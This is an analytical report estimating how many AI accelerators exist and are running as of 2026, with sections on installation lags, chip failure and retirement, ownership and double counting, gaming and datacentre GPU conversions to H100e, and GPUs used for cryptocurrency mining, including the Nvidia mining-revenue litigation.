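The missing chips may be at sites that Microsoft runs for OpenAI. Zitron couldn't establish whether the internal data included OpenAI's allocation, and ServerNews noted that the data might leave out some of these sites. Leaving them out would mostly affect the count of new chips. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* estimated that Microsoft's earlier cluster in Arizona had about 130,000 GPUs and described the new Fairwater clusters for OpenAI as significantly larger. A few Fairwater clusters could together hold 600,000 chips. However, this explanation requires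 that Bloomberg's 2-gigawatt figure also leave out these sites.

The chips could just as plausibly be in storage. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has spoken of chips sitting in inventory because the company couldn't plug them in. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft's Datacenter Freeze* found that Microsoft was freezing 1.5 gigawatts of its own projects due to open in 2025 and 2026. According to 李's *算力短缺倒逼AI基建扩张，微软拟将数据中心容量提高两倍至38GW*, the chief financial officer feared overbuilding, and many executives later regretted the pause. If those projects were for AI, they would have had room for roughly 500,000 to 700,000 Blackwells.

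Even if all 600,000 were in storage, they would amount to 1.5 million H100e, or about 6% of everything sold worldwide by the end of March 2026. Microsoft may also be unusual, since it paused construction shortly before it ran short of space. But if every buyer had installed only half of its Blackwells, about 19 million H100e would have been running in mid-2026, instead of the 25 million implied by a one-quarter lag. That is the same as a lag of about seven months. The Microsoft evidence is a good reason to take the two-quarter case seriously, but it doesn't support a lag of years.

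Microsoft could resolve the uncertainty about its own chips by publishing how many packages of each model it owns on a given date. It would need to list installed and stored chips separately and state whether the figures include OpenAI's sites. Company accounts could help for the industry as a whole. Owners normally begin to depreciate equipment when it enters service, and until then its cost can be recorded under "construction in progress". Hyperscalers don't disclose how much of that balance is chips. If they did, outsiders could track the backlog of uninstalled chips every quarter.

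### Retirement and failure

Estimates of an accelerator's working life range from about three to six years. Morgan Stanley's accounting team has assumed up to six years for GPUs. Three years looks short, because Microsoft still had many A100s in 2026 even though Nvidia had mostly stopped selling them by 2023.

Some chips also fail before they are old. Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that about 7%, and at most 27%, of Nvidia's computing capacity had failed. The total capacity of Nvidia chips was then growing about 2.3× per year, so a 7% loss implies that about 6% of working chips failed each year. A 27% loss would imply a failure rate of about 30% a year, and at that rate an owner would lose more than half of a fleet within three years.

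The next table shows what share of all the computing power ever sold would be out of use if sales had grown by a factor of g each year for a long time. The share sold more than L years ago is 1 ÷ g^L. The share lost to failures at a rate of f per year is f ÷ (f + ln g).

| Growth in sales per year | Retired after 3 years | Retired after 6 years | Lost to failures at 6% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3× | 3% | 0.1% | 5% |
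| 2.5× | 6% | 0.4% | 6% |
| 2.0× | 13% | 2% | 8% |
| 1.5× | 30% | 9% | 13% |
| 1.2× | 58% | 33% | 25% |

(The columns shouldn't be added together, because some chips would fail before reaching retirement age.)

Retirements would pass 10% of the total only if annual growth fell below about 2.2× with a three-year chip life, or about 1.5× with a six-year life. If 6% of chips failed each year, failures would pass 10% of the total when annual growth fell below about 1.7×.

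The effect of a slowdown would take a few years to appear. Suppose the world adds 29 million H100e a year from 2026 through 2029. The sold stock would grow from about 49 million at the end of 2026 to about 136 million at the end of 2029. If chips last three years, all 49 million H100e sold by the end of 2026 would be retired by then, or 36% of the total, whereas if they last six years, only the chips sold before 2024 would be, or about 1%. A forecast to 2030 therefore needs an explicit assumption about lifetimes, although an estimate for 2026 can do without one.

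A shortage of power could also shorten those lifetimes, because an owner who replaces A100s with B200s gets about three times as much computing power from the same electricity. If a datacentre has no space for new chips, removing old ones that still work can make sense. None of the lifetime estimates above account for this.

### Who owns the chips

Sales data don't normally show who the final owner is. Nvidia's regulatory filings list its largest customers anonymously, and some of them, such as Supermicro, resell the chips in servers. Epoch AI had to combine the filings with analysts' estimates to work out who ended up with the chips.

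For 2025 it relied mainly on Nvidia's statements that large cloud providers brought in about half of its datacentre revenue, and on analysts' estimates for each company. It then adjusted the shares to fit the companies' capital spending:

| Company | Estimated share of Nvidia's 2025 datacentre revenue |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% |
| Meta | about 13% |
| Amazon | about 9% |
| Google | about 9% |
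| Oracle | 7–8% |

The hyperscalers' combined share is somewhat uncertain because Nvidia's wording doesn't make clear whether its figures include Meta. For most of 2025, Nvidia put the share of large cloud providers at about 50%, which Epoch AI takes to exclude Meta. In the quarter to January 2026, it put the share of its top five customers at "slightly over 50%", apparently including Meta. If the earlier figures also included Meta, the hyperscalers' combined share would be several percentage points lower.

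The order changes once custom chips are included. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or roughly 5 million H100e, including its TPUs. Meta owned about 2.3 million. The five hyperscalers together owned 71% of the world total, which leaves about 7 million for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle combined.

Epoch estimates the hyperscalers' holdings from sales, but xAI's from capacity that is already running. A chip stored in a Microsoft warehouse therefore counts as Microsoft's, while an xAI chip that isn't running yet falls under "Other".

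#### Owners, users and double counting

The company that owns a chip is often not the one that uses it. Google says about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and runs Google's own models for businesses. Meta owns more chips than OpenAI rents, but in late 2025 it began signing large deals to rent chips from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Microsoft rents chips to OpenAI and rents others from Oracle and smaller clouds.

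A company's use is therefore:

computing power used = owned + rented from others − rented to others

Across all companies, total use equals total ownership, because every chip one company rents belongs to another. Adding one company's owned chips to another's rented ones can therefore count the same chips twice. At the end of 2025, xAI's two Colossus sites had about 550,000 H100e and Anthropic used about a million, for a total of about 1.55 million. Anthropic has since rented Colossus 1, which has 300,000 H100e. Counting those chips under both companies gives 1.85 million, but the total is still 1.55 million because the deal created no new chips.

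Double counting gets worse when more companies are involved with the same chips. If CoreWeave owns 100,000 chips and rents them to Microsoft, which uses them to serve OpenAI, all three companies can truthfully include them in their capacity. A forecaster who adds up their announced capacities gets 300,000 chips.

It isn't always clear whether a published capacity figure includes rentals. According to IT之家's *消息称微软计划用时6年将数据中心容量提升超200%* (2026) and 李, Bloomberg's figures for Microsoft exclude capacity rented from neoclouds, but according to ServerNews' *Microsoft намерена получить 38 ГВт мощностей ЦОД к 2032 году* (2026), they include it. If they include it, some of Microsoft's 12 gigawatts also belongs to CoreWeave and similar companies, and adding up every cloud company's capacity would count that part twice.

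#### How much is outside the cloud

The 29% that the five hyperscalers didn't own at the end of 2025 was about 5.8 million H100e. Chinese owners had about 1.2 million of that, not counting smuggled chips, and xAI had about 550,000. Epoch has no full breakdown of the remaining 4 million or so, 20% of the world total. Neoclouds must own a large part of it, so a reasonable guess is that 5% to 15% of the world total is outside any cloud. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how much the neoclouds own.

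If chips are installed one to two quarters after they are sold, 25 to 31 million of the 39 million H100e sold by September 2026 would be installed by then. Subtracting 6% for failures and 5% to 15% for chips outside the cloud leaves about 20 to 28 million running in cloud datacentres, if the ownership shares haven't changed much since 2025.

That range counts every chip the hyperscalers own as cloud. A narrower definition that included only chips serving cloud customers would exclude nearly all of Meta's chips and about half of Google's, which together made up 24% of the world total at the end of 2025. The range would then fall to about 14 to 21 million H100e, so the choice of definition changes the estimate about as much as the choice between a one-quarter and a two-quarter lag.

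## Gaming, personal-computer and graphics GPUs

The word "GPU" covers any chip designed to draw images, including hundreds of millions that never run an AI model. A forecaster who treats a GPU market report as a count of AI chips will get a total many times too high. Counting only flagship accelerators gives a total that is too low, because some gaming cards and cheaper datacentre cards also do AI work.

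### How many there are

Most personal computers have integrated graphics, meaning the GPU is part of the main processor. Gaming computers and workstations usually have a separate GPU with its own memory, either on a card in a desktop or on the main board of a laptop.

The usual source for shipments is Jon Peddie Research, an American firm that tracks graphics hardware. Peddie (2026), in *PC GPU shipments declined -3.6% quarter to quarter*, counted 72.8 million PC GPUs of both kinds in the third quarter of 2026, and separately estimated 3.75 million datacentre GPUs. The table adds the three quarters before that:

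| Quarter | All PC GPUs (million) | Desktop cards (million) | Datacentre GPUs (million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct to Dec 2025 | 75.6 | 11.9 | 2.2 |
| Jan to Mar 2026 | 70.3 | 11.8 | 2.6 |
| Apr to Jun 2026 | 75.5 | 12.5 | 2.9 |
| Jul to Sep 2026 | 72.8 | 11.2 | 3.75 |
| Whole year | 294 | 47 | 11.5 |

The earlier PC totals come from Peddie's *PC GPU shipments increased 10.4% Q-Q, up 1.1% Y-Y* and *Q1’26 PC GPU shipments decreased by -7.5% from last quarter*. Peddie gives "756 million" for the last quarter of 2025, which must be a misprint for 75.6 million. The desktop figures come from Peddie's *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (2026) and *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*, and from PC Gamer's *The latest market data shows GPU shipments are holding up for now* (2026). The first three datacentre figures are calculated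 backwards from 3.75 million using Peddie's growth rates.

PC GPUs outsold datacentre GPUs by about 26 chips to 1 over the year, but most of the PC GPUs were integrated. Integrated graphics made up 54.9 million of the third-quarter total (Peddie, 2026, *Third-quarter client CPU shipments declined*), which leaves about 17.9 million separate GPUs. The same subtraction gives 18.9 million for the second quarter. At that rate, roughly 74 million separate GPUs sell each year.

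These figures are approximate. The subtraction implies that shipments of separate GPUs fell 5% between the two quarters, but Peddie put the fall at 8.4%. For desktop cards, one of the firm's reports gives a fall of 4% and another gives 9.9%. PC Gamer also doubts the quality of the data and notes that a card that has shipped may not have been sold.

The datacentre column is probably too high as a count of packages. The revenue method gives about 1.6 to 2.1 million Nvidia packages for August to October 2026, roughly half of Peddie's figure for a slightly earlier quarter. Peddie may be counting dies, as Jensen Huang does. Peddie's *Q3’25 PC GPU shipments increased by 2.5% from last quarter* reports that datacentre GPUs rose by an average of 145% in a single quarter. Working back through the growth rates gives about 1.9 million for that quarter, while Epoch's estimate for Nvidia is 1.03 million.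 Counting two dies for each Blackwell would explain most of the difference. A sudden increase in shipments of cheap cards could also explain it, but seems less likely.

### A gaming card in H100e

Nvidia advertises the RTX 5090, its fastest gaming card of 2025, at 3,352 trillion AI operations per second. Dividing that by the H100's 1,979 trillion would make the card worth 1.7 H100s, which is four times too high. The advertised figure is for 4-bit numbers and uses the shortcut that skips zeros. Removing the shortcut halves it, and moving to 8-bit numbers halves it again:

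RTX 5090 = 3,352 ÷ 2 ÷ 2 ÷ 1,979 = 0.42 H100e

Even 0.42 H100e overstates the card's value for training, because Nvidia's gaming cards run at half speed when they add up 8-bit results at the higher precision that training often needs. At that speed, the card is worth 0.21 H100e. Cheaper gaming cards are much weaker. The calculation that gave 0.42 for this card gives 0.08 for an RTX 5060, a mainstream card from the same generation.

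The rest of the specification shows why a pile of gaming cards can't replace a cluster of H100s:

| | RTX 5090 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 32 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory speed (terabytes per second) | 1.8 | 3.35 |
| Speed of links to other chips (gigabytes per second) | 128 | 900 |
| Maximum power | 575 W | 700 W |
| Power per H100e | about 1,360 W | 700 W |

A model that fills the 640 GB of memory on eight H100s would need 20 RTX 5090s to hold it. Those 20 cards have a combined rated computing power of about 8.5 H100e, slightly more than the eight H100s. But they would draw twice as much electricity, and they would have to pass intermediate results over links one-seventh as fast, so they would spend much of their time waiting for data.

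The H100e figure understates the RTX 5090's usefulness to hobbyists and small companies running small models that fit in its 32 GB of memory. Memory speed often limits how fast a chip can generate text, and the RTX 5090 has 54% of the H100's memory speed at a small fraction of the price.

### Why Epoch leaves them out

Epoch AI excludes Nvidia's gaming, professional and car chips because they are less suitable for major AI workloads, and because close to 90% of Nvidia's revenue in recent years has come from datacentres.

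The revenue figure is accurate for 2026. Tech4Gamers' *Nvidia No Longer Reporting Gaming GPU Sales In Investor Reports* put revenue from Edge Computing, the category that now includes gaming, at $6.4 billion in the quarter to April, or 7.84% of the total. The figure is less accurate for the early years in Epoch's database. Data Center Dynamics (2024) reported that Nvidia's total revenue rose 126% to $60.9 billion in the fiscal year that covered most of 2023. Datacentres brought in about 78% of revenue that year, up from 56% the year before.

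A share of revenue can also be very different from a share of chips or of computing power. In the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia's compute revenue would have bought about 1.4 million B300s. Peddie's growth rate for separate GPUs implies that about 17 million shipped in the first quarter of the year. If 15 million were Nvidia's and they averaged 0.1 H100e, the comparison looks like this:

| Measure | Datacentre | Everything else | Datacentre share |
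|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $75.2 billion | $6.4 billion | 92% |
| Computing power on paper | 3.5 million H100e | 1.5 million H100e | 70% |
| Chips | 1.4 million | 15 million | 9% |

Judging by revenue greatly understates the nominal computing capacity of gaming cards, because gamers pay far less for the same number of operations. At its launch price of $1,999, an RTX 5090 cost about $4,700 per H100e, compared with about $17,000 per H100e for a B300.

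How these cards are used is a better reason to exclude them. Most are in people's homes, where they run games for a few hours a day and are otherwise idle or switched off. If their owners used them for AI 2% of the time, the 15 million cards would add the equivalent of 30,000 H100s working full time, less than 1% of what Nvidia's datacentre chips added that quarter. A count of accelerators in cloud datacentres also wouldn't include cards in people's homes.

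Nvidia's new accounts make gaming sales harder to estimate. According to Our World in Data (2026), Nvidia used to report gaming, professional graphics, cars and "OEM & Other" separately, but combined them in April 2026. OC3D's *Nvidia no longer reports its “gaming” revenue separately in its financials* lists games consoles, robotics and mobile-network base stations among the products in the new category. The old gaming figure included cards that people bought to mine cryptocurrency, so it wasn't an exact measure of gamers' purchases either.

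### Gaming cards in datacentres

Some gaming cards end up in datacentres because they are cheap. In late 2017 Nvidia changed the licence for its GeForce driver, the software that runs its gaming cards, to forbid datacentre use except for blockchain processing, though it said it didn't intend to stop non-commercial research. Marketplaces such as Vast.ai and RunPod still rent out RTX 4090s, the previous top model, by the hour.

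No good count of these cards exists, but the number would have to be enormous to change the world total much. Half a million RTX 5090s in datacentres would add about 210,000 H100e, or 0.5% of the world's sold stock in September 2026.

China is the most likely place to have a large number of gaming GPUs in datacentres. The United States restricted exports of the RTX 4090 to China in October 2023. Hardware websites then reported that Chinese workshops were moving the GPU and memory from these cards onto slimmer boards, so that several could fit in one server. Later versions had 48 GB of memory, double the original amount. Nvidia records the original sale as gaming revenue, so Epoch's method misses these cards.

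By its specifications, an RTX 4090 is equivalent to about 0.33 H100e. If workshops had converted 100,000 of them, China would have another 33,000 H100e. That is less than 0.1% of the world's stock, but nearly 3% of the 1.2 million H100e that China had from legal imports and domestic production at the end of 2025. Omitting them would still be a small error compared with the uncertainty about smuggled accelerators.

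### Cheaper datacentre cards

Nvidia also sells datacentre cards that are more like gaming cards than like an H100. Cloud companies use them to run small AI models, convert video, stream games and provide remote desktops, and one card may do several of these jobs in a day. Flagship chips such as the H100 are poorly suited to the graphics work, because only a small part of an H100 can render images.

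| Card | Memory | H100e per card |
|---|---|---|
| T4 | 16 GB | 0.07 |
| L4 | 24 GB | 0.12 |
| L40 | 48 GB | 0.18 |
| L40S | 48 GB | 0.37 |
| RTX Pro 6000 | 96 GB | 0.51 |

Epoch's model doesn't include L40s, so it counts the money spent on them as spending on flagships. This makes little difference to the H100e total. If Nvidia sold $2.5 billion of L40s in 2023, the midpoint of one analyst's forecast, at $7,500 each, that would be 333,000 cards, or about 60,000 H100e. Epoch's model would convert the same money into about 81,000 H100s. The error is even smaller for the RTX Pro 6000. At its launch price of around $8,500, it cost about $17,000 per H100e, almost the same as a B300.

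The number of chips is much more sensitive. Data Center Dynamics reported that the chip research firm TechInsights found Nvidia shipped 3.76 million datacentre GPUs in 2023, up 42% from 2022, which implies about 2.65 million in 2022. TweakTown's *NVIDIA reportedly has 98% of the AI GPU market* put the corresponding revenue at $36.2 billion in 2023 and $10.9 billion in 2022. The average price was therefore about $9,600 in 2023 and $4,100 in 2022, well below the price of any flagship.

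Epoch's prices imply far fewer chips. If A100s, at about $12,200 each, made up a fifth of 2023 revenue and H100s, at $30,700 each, made up the rest, Nvidia sold 1.54 million flagships at an average price of $23,500. For 2022, when nearly all the flagships were A100s, the estimate is about 0.89 million. TechInsights' counts are higher by 2.2 million chips in 2023 and 1.8 million in 2022.

Lower-grade cards could fill the gap if there were enough of them at a low enough price. With total revenue R, total units U, an average flagship price F and an average price p for the cheaper cards:

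flagships = (R − p × U) ÷ (F − p)

The table shows the result if the cheaper cards cost $2,000 each, roughly what a T4 or L4 might sell for:

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All Nvidia datacentre GPUs (TechInsights) | 2.65 million | 3.76 million |
| Flagships | 0.55 million | 1.33 million |
| Cheaper cards | 2.10 million | 2.43 million |
| Cheaper cards' share of revenue | 39% | 13% |

This is believable for 2023. Sales of cheap cards grew slowly, while flagship sales more than doubled after ChatGPT came out. A 13% share of revenue would be about $4.9 billion, which isn't absurd if L40s alone were expected to bring in $2 billion to $3 billion. The 2022 result is harder to accept, because Epoch describes the A100 as dominant that year and a 39% share leaves less room for it. The 2022 share falls to 18% if the cheap cards cost only $1,000 each. Lower-grade cards probably explain most of the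 gap, but TechInsights may also have counted some units differently.

TechInsights' definition of the processor market supports this explanation. CRN's *Google Was The Third Biggest Data Center Processor Supplier Last Year* (2024) reports that it includes every kind of processor designed for datacentres, whether or not it runs AI. TechInsights also counted 2 million Google TPUs and 500,000 accelerators from other companies in 2023. Its total of 6.3 million for 2023 alone is about twice the 3.1 million in Epoch's table for all years before 2024.

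If the cheaper cards took 13% of the revenue in 2023, Epoch's model overstates that year's flagships by about 200,000, worth roughly 150,000 H100e. It also leaves out 2.4 million cheaper cards, which would be worth 160,000 H100e if they were all T4s or 290,000 if they were all L4s. The two errors largely cancel in H100e, even though the model includes less than half as many chips as TechInsights counted.

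TechInsights' revenue estimates also depend heavily on the definition used. Its *Data-Center AI Chip Market* (2024) valued the 2023 market for "data-center AI chips" at $17.7 billion and gave Nvidia 65% of it, or about $11.5 billion. That is less than a third of the $36.2 billion the same firm gave for Nvidia's datacentre GPUs. Intel's 22% share suggests that the total included some ordinary server processors, since Intel sold few accelerators. Dividing the $11.5 billion by the larger unit count would give an average price of about $3,100, which is meaningless because the two figures use different definitions.

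### Accelerators that do science

Flagship accelerators aren't always used for AI. Epoch AI's AMD estimate, for example, includes the roughly 44,500 MI300As in the physics supercomputer El Capitan. Based on AMD's specifications, they are equivalent to about 44,000 H100e, so removing them would lower the September 2026 total by 0.1%. Ten more machines of that size would make up only a little over 1% of the total.

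H100e is a poor measure of how well a machine can run physics simulations, because these often need 64-bit numbers rather than 8-bit ones. Newer AI chips are becoming less suited to this work. Nvidia's B200 can do about 37 trillion 64-bit operations per second, but the B300 can do only about 1.3 trillion. Research centres can still buy other chips for simulation, but the chips that dominate recent sales are unlikely to be doing much of it.

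Cloud customers also rent accelerators for engineering simulations, drug research and visual effects, but there is no public breakdown of these jobs. If they took up 2% of the world's accelerator capacity, the deduction would be about 0.8 million H100e, which is much more than El Capitan but less than the uncertainty in the sales estimates.

### How much the definition changes the total

The next table applies three definitions to the sold stock at the end of September 2026. The narrow one starts from the extrapolated 39 million H100e and assumes that chips sold since Epoch's January table average 2 H100e each. The middle one assumes that Nvidia has sold about 2.4 million cheaper datacentre cards a year since 2022. The broad one adds four years of separate PC GPUs at 74 million a year, worth 0.05 to 0.10 H100e each. (An RTX 3060, a popular card from 2021, is worth about 0.05.)

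| Definition | Chips (million) | H100e (million) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: flagship accelerators, without El Capitan | about 31 | 39 |
| Middle: all datacentre accelerators and cards | about 42 | 39–40 |
| Broad: all of those and separate PC GPUs | about 340 | 54–70 |

The middle definition includes a third more chips than the narrow one but adds almost no computing power. The broad definition multiplies the number of chips by 11 and adds 40% to 80% to the computing power. Little of that added power is used for AI, because the extra cards are in homes and offices and rarely run it. Neither wider definition changes the estimate of 20 to 28 million H100e running in cloud datacentres.

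An even broader definition would include the AI processors in phones, cars and household devices. In *AI processor sales are moving all the needles*, Peddie expected shipments of these chips to far exceed those for datacentres. A count of "AI chips" that included them would reflect sales of consumer electronics more than the capacity to train or run large models.

Including PC GPUs would also understate the growth rate. The sold stock of accelerators grew 2.4×, from 16 million H100e in September 2025 to about 39 million a year later. With 22 million H100e of PC GPUs added in both years, the total would have grown only 1.6×, from 38 million to 61 million.

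The distortion should shrink as accelerators make up more of the total. Peddie expects desktop card shipments to fall from 44.8 million in 2025 to 33.6 million in 2028, or 9.1% a year, although one quarter earlier the firm forecast a decline of only 2.5% a year to 2030. Part of the cause is that AI datacentres are taking a growing share of the world's memory production, which makes gaming cards more expensive and drives some buyers away (Peddie, 2026, *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise*).

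## Cryptocurrency mining

Between 2017 and 2022, cryptocurrency miners bought millions of gaming cards. These purchases distorted Nvidia's sales figures, and Bitcoin mining sites can still distort estimates based on electricity use.

To mine cryptocurrency, a computer takes a list of new transactions and tries random numbers until one passes a test. The owner of the first computer to succeed earns new coins. The number of guesses per second is called the hash rate, usually given in megahashes (millions of guesses) per second, or MH/s. A GPU can make many guesses at once. Mining Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency after Bitcoin, also required reading from a table of several gigabytes for each guess. Graphics cards have the fast memory for this, which reduced the advantage of specially designed chips.

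Bitcoin's mining test needs almost no memory, so manufacturers can fill a chip with copies of one small circuit. McDonald (2021) notes in *Ethereum Emissions* that such chips dominate Bitcoin mining and can mine only Bitcoin and related coins. These chips can't run AI models, so they don't belong in any count of GPUs or AI chips.

### Miners in the gaming figures

Nvidia sells most of its gaming chips to companies that build cards, so it doesn't see who ends up using them. Miners bought cards in shops and in bulk from the card makers. A former Nvidia account manager in China described orders of 50,000 or 100,000 cards. Nvidia recorded all of this as gaming revenue.

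In May 2017 Nvidia launched separate cards for miners and reported their sales under "OEM", a small catch-all category. This made some mining revenue visible in its accounts, but miners kept buying gaming cards too. In May 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that mining had been a significant factor in the growth of Nvidia's gaming revenue between May and October 2017, and that Nvidia had failed to disclose this (*In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation*, 2022). Nvidia agreed to pay $5.5 million without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2022).

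The order also found that Nvidia couldn't track which gaming GPUs went to miners. Its staff had to estimate the effect using assumptions, so even Nvidia may not have an exact figure.

Shareholders who sued Nvidia in 2018 hired a consulting firm, Prysm, to make its own estimate. The table combines Prysm's figures with the mining-card revenue that Nvidia reported, both from Fletcher (2023), in *E. Ohman J:or Fonder AB v. NVIDIA Corp*, an appeal court's opinion in the case:

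| Period | Reported mining-card revenue ($ million) | Prysm's estimate of all mining revenue ($ million) | Implied mining revenue within gaming ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to Jul 2017 | 150 | 349 | 199 |
| Aug to Oct 2017 | 70 | 299 | 229 |
| Nov 2017 to Jan 2018 | 75 | 541 | 466 |
| Feb to Jul 2018 | 307 | 539 | 232 |
| Total | 602 | 1,728 | 1,126 |

On these figures, about 65% of mining revenue was in the gaming category. However, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Exclude and Granting Motion for Class Certification* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang telling analysts in August 2017 that the mining cards served "the large majority of the cryptocurrency demand". Prysm estimates their share for that quarter at 43%.

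The investment bank RBC independently estimated Nvidia's mining revenue between February 2017 and July 2018 at $1.95 billion, which was $1.35 billion more than Nvidia had reported. Fletcher scaled that excess down from 18 months to 15 and got $1.125 billion, almost exactly Prysm's figure. This scaling assumes that miners bought the same amount every month. But sales were probably lower in the three months left out, because the price of Ether, Ethereum's coin, only began to climb steeply in the spring of 2017. If so, RBC's figure for the remaining 15 months would be higher than Prysm's.

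Judge Gabriel Sanchez dissented from Fletcher's opinion and had broader objections. Prysm assumed that Nvidia had 69% of the market for mining GPUs throughout the period, based on Jon Peddie Research's estimates for just two quarters, and nobody outside that firm could check its model. The complaint didn't explain RBC's assumptions either.

Sanchez also cited an internal Nvidia study of miners' purchases in China. It estimated that gaming cards made up all of those purchases before the mining cards launched, 64% in June 2017 and 27% in July, when miners bought about 272,000 mining cards and 100,000 gaming cards. The judges disagreed about whether this trend continued or applied outside China. Either way, a forecaster can't correct Nvidia's gaming revenue by subtracting a fixed percentage for miners, because gaming cards' share of miners' purchases could fall by more than half in a month.

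No court is likely to decide which estimate is right. The 2023 opinion held only that the shareholders' allegations were detailed enough for the case to continue. According to *In re NVIDIA Corporation Securities Litigation*, a page by the shareholders' lawyers, BLB&G, the two sides signed a $290 million settlement on 24 November 2026, and the shareholders asked the court for preliminary approval the same day. Borja (2026) reported in *Nvidia agrees to $290 million settlement over 2018 crypto mining GPU sales* that Nvidia did not admit wrongdoing.

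Nvidia tried again to separate miners from gamers during the next boom. In 2021 it introduced a new series of mining cards, CMP HX, which had no video outputs, and limited the speed at which many of its new gaming cards could mine Ethereum. The mining cards brought in about $550 million in fiscal 2022, again outside the gaming category. At an assumed $500 each, that would be 1.1 million cards. (The SEC order uses the name CMP for the 2017 cards as well, so it is easy to confuse the two series.)

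None of these sales should affect Epoch AI's count of accelerators, because it starts from datacentre revenue, but they do affect any estimate that starts from Nvidia's total revenue.

### Counting cards from the hash rate

Ethereum's network provides a way to estimate the number of mining GPUs without using sales records at all:

mining GPUs = network hash rate ÷ hash rate per card

Ethereum adjusted the difficulty of its test to keep the time between new blocks of transactions at around 13 seconds, so the test became harder when miners added computing power. Websites such as Etherscan inferred the network's hash rate from the difficulty, because nobody can measure it directly.

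McDonald used Etherscan's figures to estimate Ethereum's electricity demand, which peaked at 3.3 gigawatts on 13 May 2022. Reversing the calculation gives the hash rate. McDonald multiplied the power of the cards by 1.03 for the rest of the computer, 1.10 for cooling and other site overheads, and 1.06 for grid losses, then divided by 0.90 for power supply losses. The combined factor is 1.33, so the cards drew about 2.47 gigawatts. On McDonald's trend line, a typical card produced about 0.46 MH/s per watt by then, so the peak hash rate was about 1.14 billion MH/s.

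The rate per card is much less certain:

| Assumed card | MH/s per card | Cards at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| AMD RX 590, from 2018 | 27 | 42 million |
| Typical card in McDonald's benchmarks | 50 | 23 million |
| Fastest rate consistent with Hut 8's purchase | 80 | 14 million |

The RX 590's hash rate comes from *Green NFTs* (2022), which used the RX 590 as a representative mining card. The middle row is the median power draw in McDonald's benchmarks, 109 watts, multiplied by 0.46 MH/s per watt. Hut 8, a mining company, bought between 20,000 and 60,000 GPUs in 2021 with a combined hash rate of 1.6 million MH/s, or 27 to 80 MH/s each.

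The middle estimate is the most believable because miners used a wide mix of old and new cards. In HiveOS mining software statistics from November 2021, 55% of the GPUs were Nvidia's. A third of the AMD cards were RX 580s, which are similar to the RX 590, while 17% of the Nvidia cards were the much newer RTX 3070.

Real fleets may have been slower than the benchmarks. McDonald found an efficiency of 0.38 MH/s per watt in a sample of miners who put their hardware's name in their account labels, and 0.34 in the HiveOS data. At 109 watts per card, those figures would raise the count to 28 to 31 million. Cards were slightly less efficient when both samples were taken, about six months before the peak, and the samples may leave out large mining companies.

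Specialised machines, by contrast, make the estimate too high. A few companies made single-purpose Ethereum miners, and one owner's 300 Innosilicon A10s had a median rate of 374 MH/s. The calculation counts each of those as seven or eight graphics cards. If such machines supplied 10% of the hash rate, the estimate of 23 million cards is about 2.3 million too high.

The method also misses cards that were mining other currencies that day, and it undercounts part-time miners. Huang once suggested that gamers could mine while they slept. Three gamers who each mined for eight hours a day would add only one card's worth to the average hash rate.

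Since these biases run in both directions, 20 to 30 million is a reasonable range for the peak. At today's rate, 23 million is only about four months of sales of separate PC GPUs. Most of those cards were already in the gaming shipment figures, so adding them to a total for gaming GPUs would count them twice.

Prysm used the same method for 2017 and 2018. It added up the increases in hash rate on three networks, divided the total by the hash rate of a GTX 1060, a cheap Nvidia gaming card, and got at least 16.9 million GPUs. That figure isn't really a minimum, because assuming a slow card makes the number of cards larger. Fletcher called the choice of card conservative, which is fair for revenue.

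McDonald estimates that Ethereum used 9.9 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2018, an average of 1.13 gigawatts. Removing the overheads and dividing by 109 watts per card gives about 8 million cards, which is much lower than Prysm's figure. The gap can't confidently be attributed to the assumed card alone, because Prysm's figure also covers two other currencies and the average for the year is lower than the peak.

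### What the cards could do for AI

At the RTX 3060's rate of 0.05 H100e per card, 23 million mining cards come to 1.15 million H100e. That is a lot for 2022, since all the accelerators in Epoch's table from before 2024 add up to only about 1.6 million H100e.

That conversion is generous, because many of the cards were much older than the RTX 3060 and had no circuits for fast AI arithmetic. An RX 590 does about 7 trillion operations per second, or less than 0.004 H100e. If the Nvidia cards averaged 0.05 H100e and the AMD cards contributed almost nothing, the total would be about 0.6 million H100e.

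Little of that smaller total could have been used for a large model. The RTX 3070 and the common version of the RX 580 have 8 GB of memory each, so a model that fills eight H100s would need 80 of these cards. Mining cards also had even slower links than gaming cards normally do. Each card makes its guesses independently and needs almost no communication, so miners typically connected it to the computer through a single link that carried at most about 1 gigabyte per second.

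The rest of a mining computer was just as basic. Most of Ethereum's hash rate came from machines with around six GPUs, and McDonald found that a dedicated mining machine might use only 20 watts for everything besides the GPUs. An owner who wanted to do serious AI work would have had to replace almost everything except the cards. Small models that fit on one card were a more realistic use.

### After Ethereum stopped mining

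Ethereum ended mining on 15 September 2022, when it switched to a system in which people deposit coins instead of competing with hardware. Miners lost the main source of income from millions of cards. Some moved their cards to smaller currencies, but these paid too little to support them all. Many sold their cards second-hand, mostly for use in ordinary PCs, and others switched them off or rented them out for graphics work and small AI jobs. There is no good estimate of how many cards were moved to other currencies, sold, switched off or rented out.

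Resold cards can reduce sales of new ones without adding to the number of chips. In November 2018, after the previous boom ended and demand from miners fell, Nvidia took a $57 million charge for older components and chips. A forecaster looking only at gaming revenue might have mistaken the fall in demand for gamers losing interest.

The old cards hardly affect a count of AI chips any more. If all 23 million still worked and each was worth 0.05 H100e, they would add 3% to the 39 million H100e of accelerators sold by September 2026. Those that do AI work in datacentres must add far less.

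### Mining sites that become AI datacentres

Mining now causes a different problem, because some mining companies have moved into AI. CoreWeave began in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto, which mined Ethereum with GPUs. It changed its name in 2019 and built a business renting out GPUs. It bought its current H100s and Blackwells new rather than keeping them from its mining days, so Nvidia's datacentre revenue already includes them.

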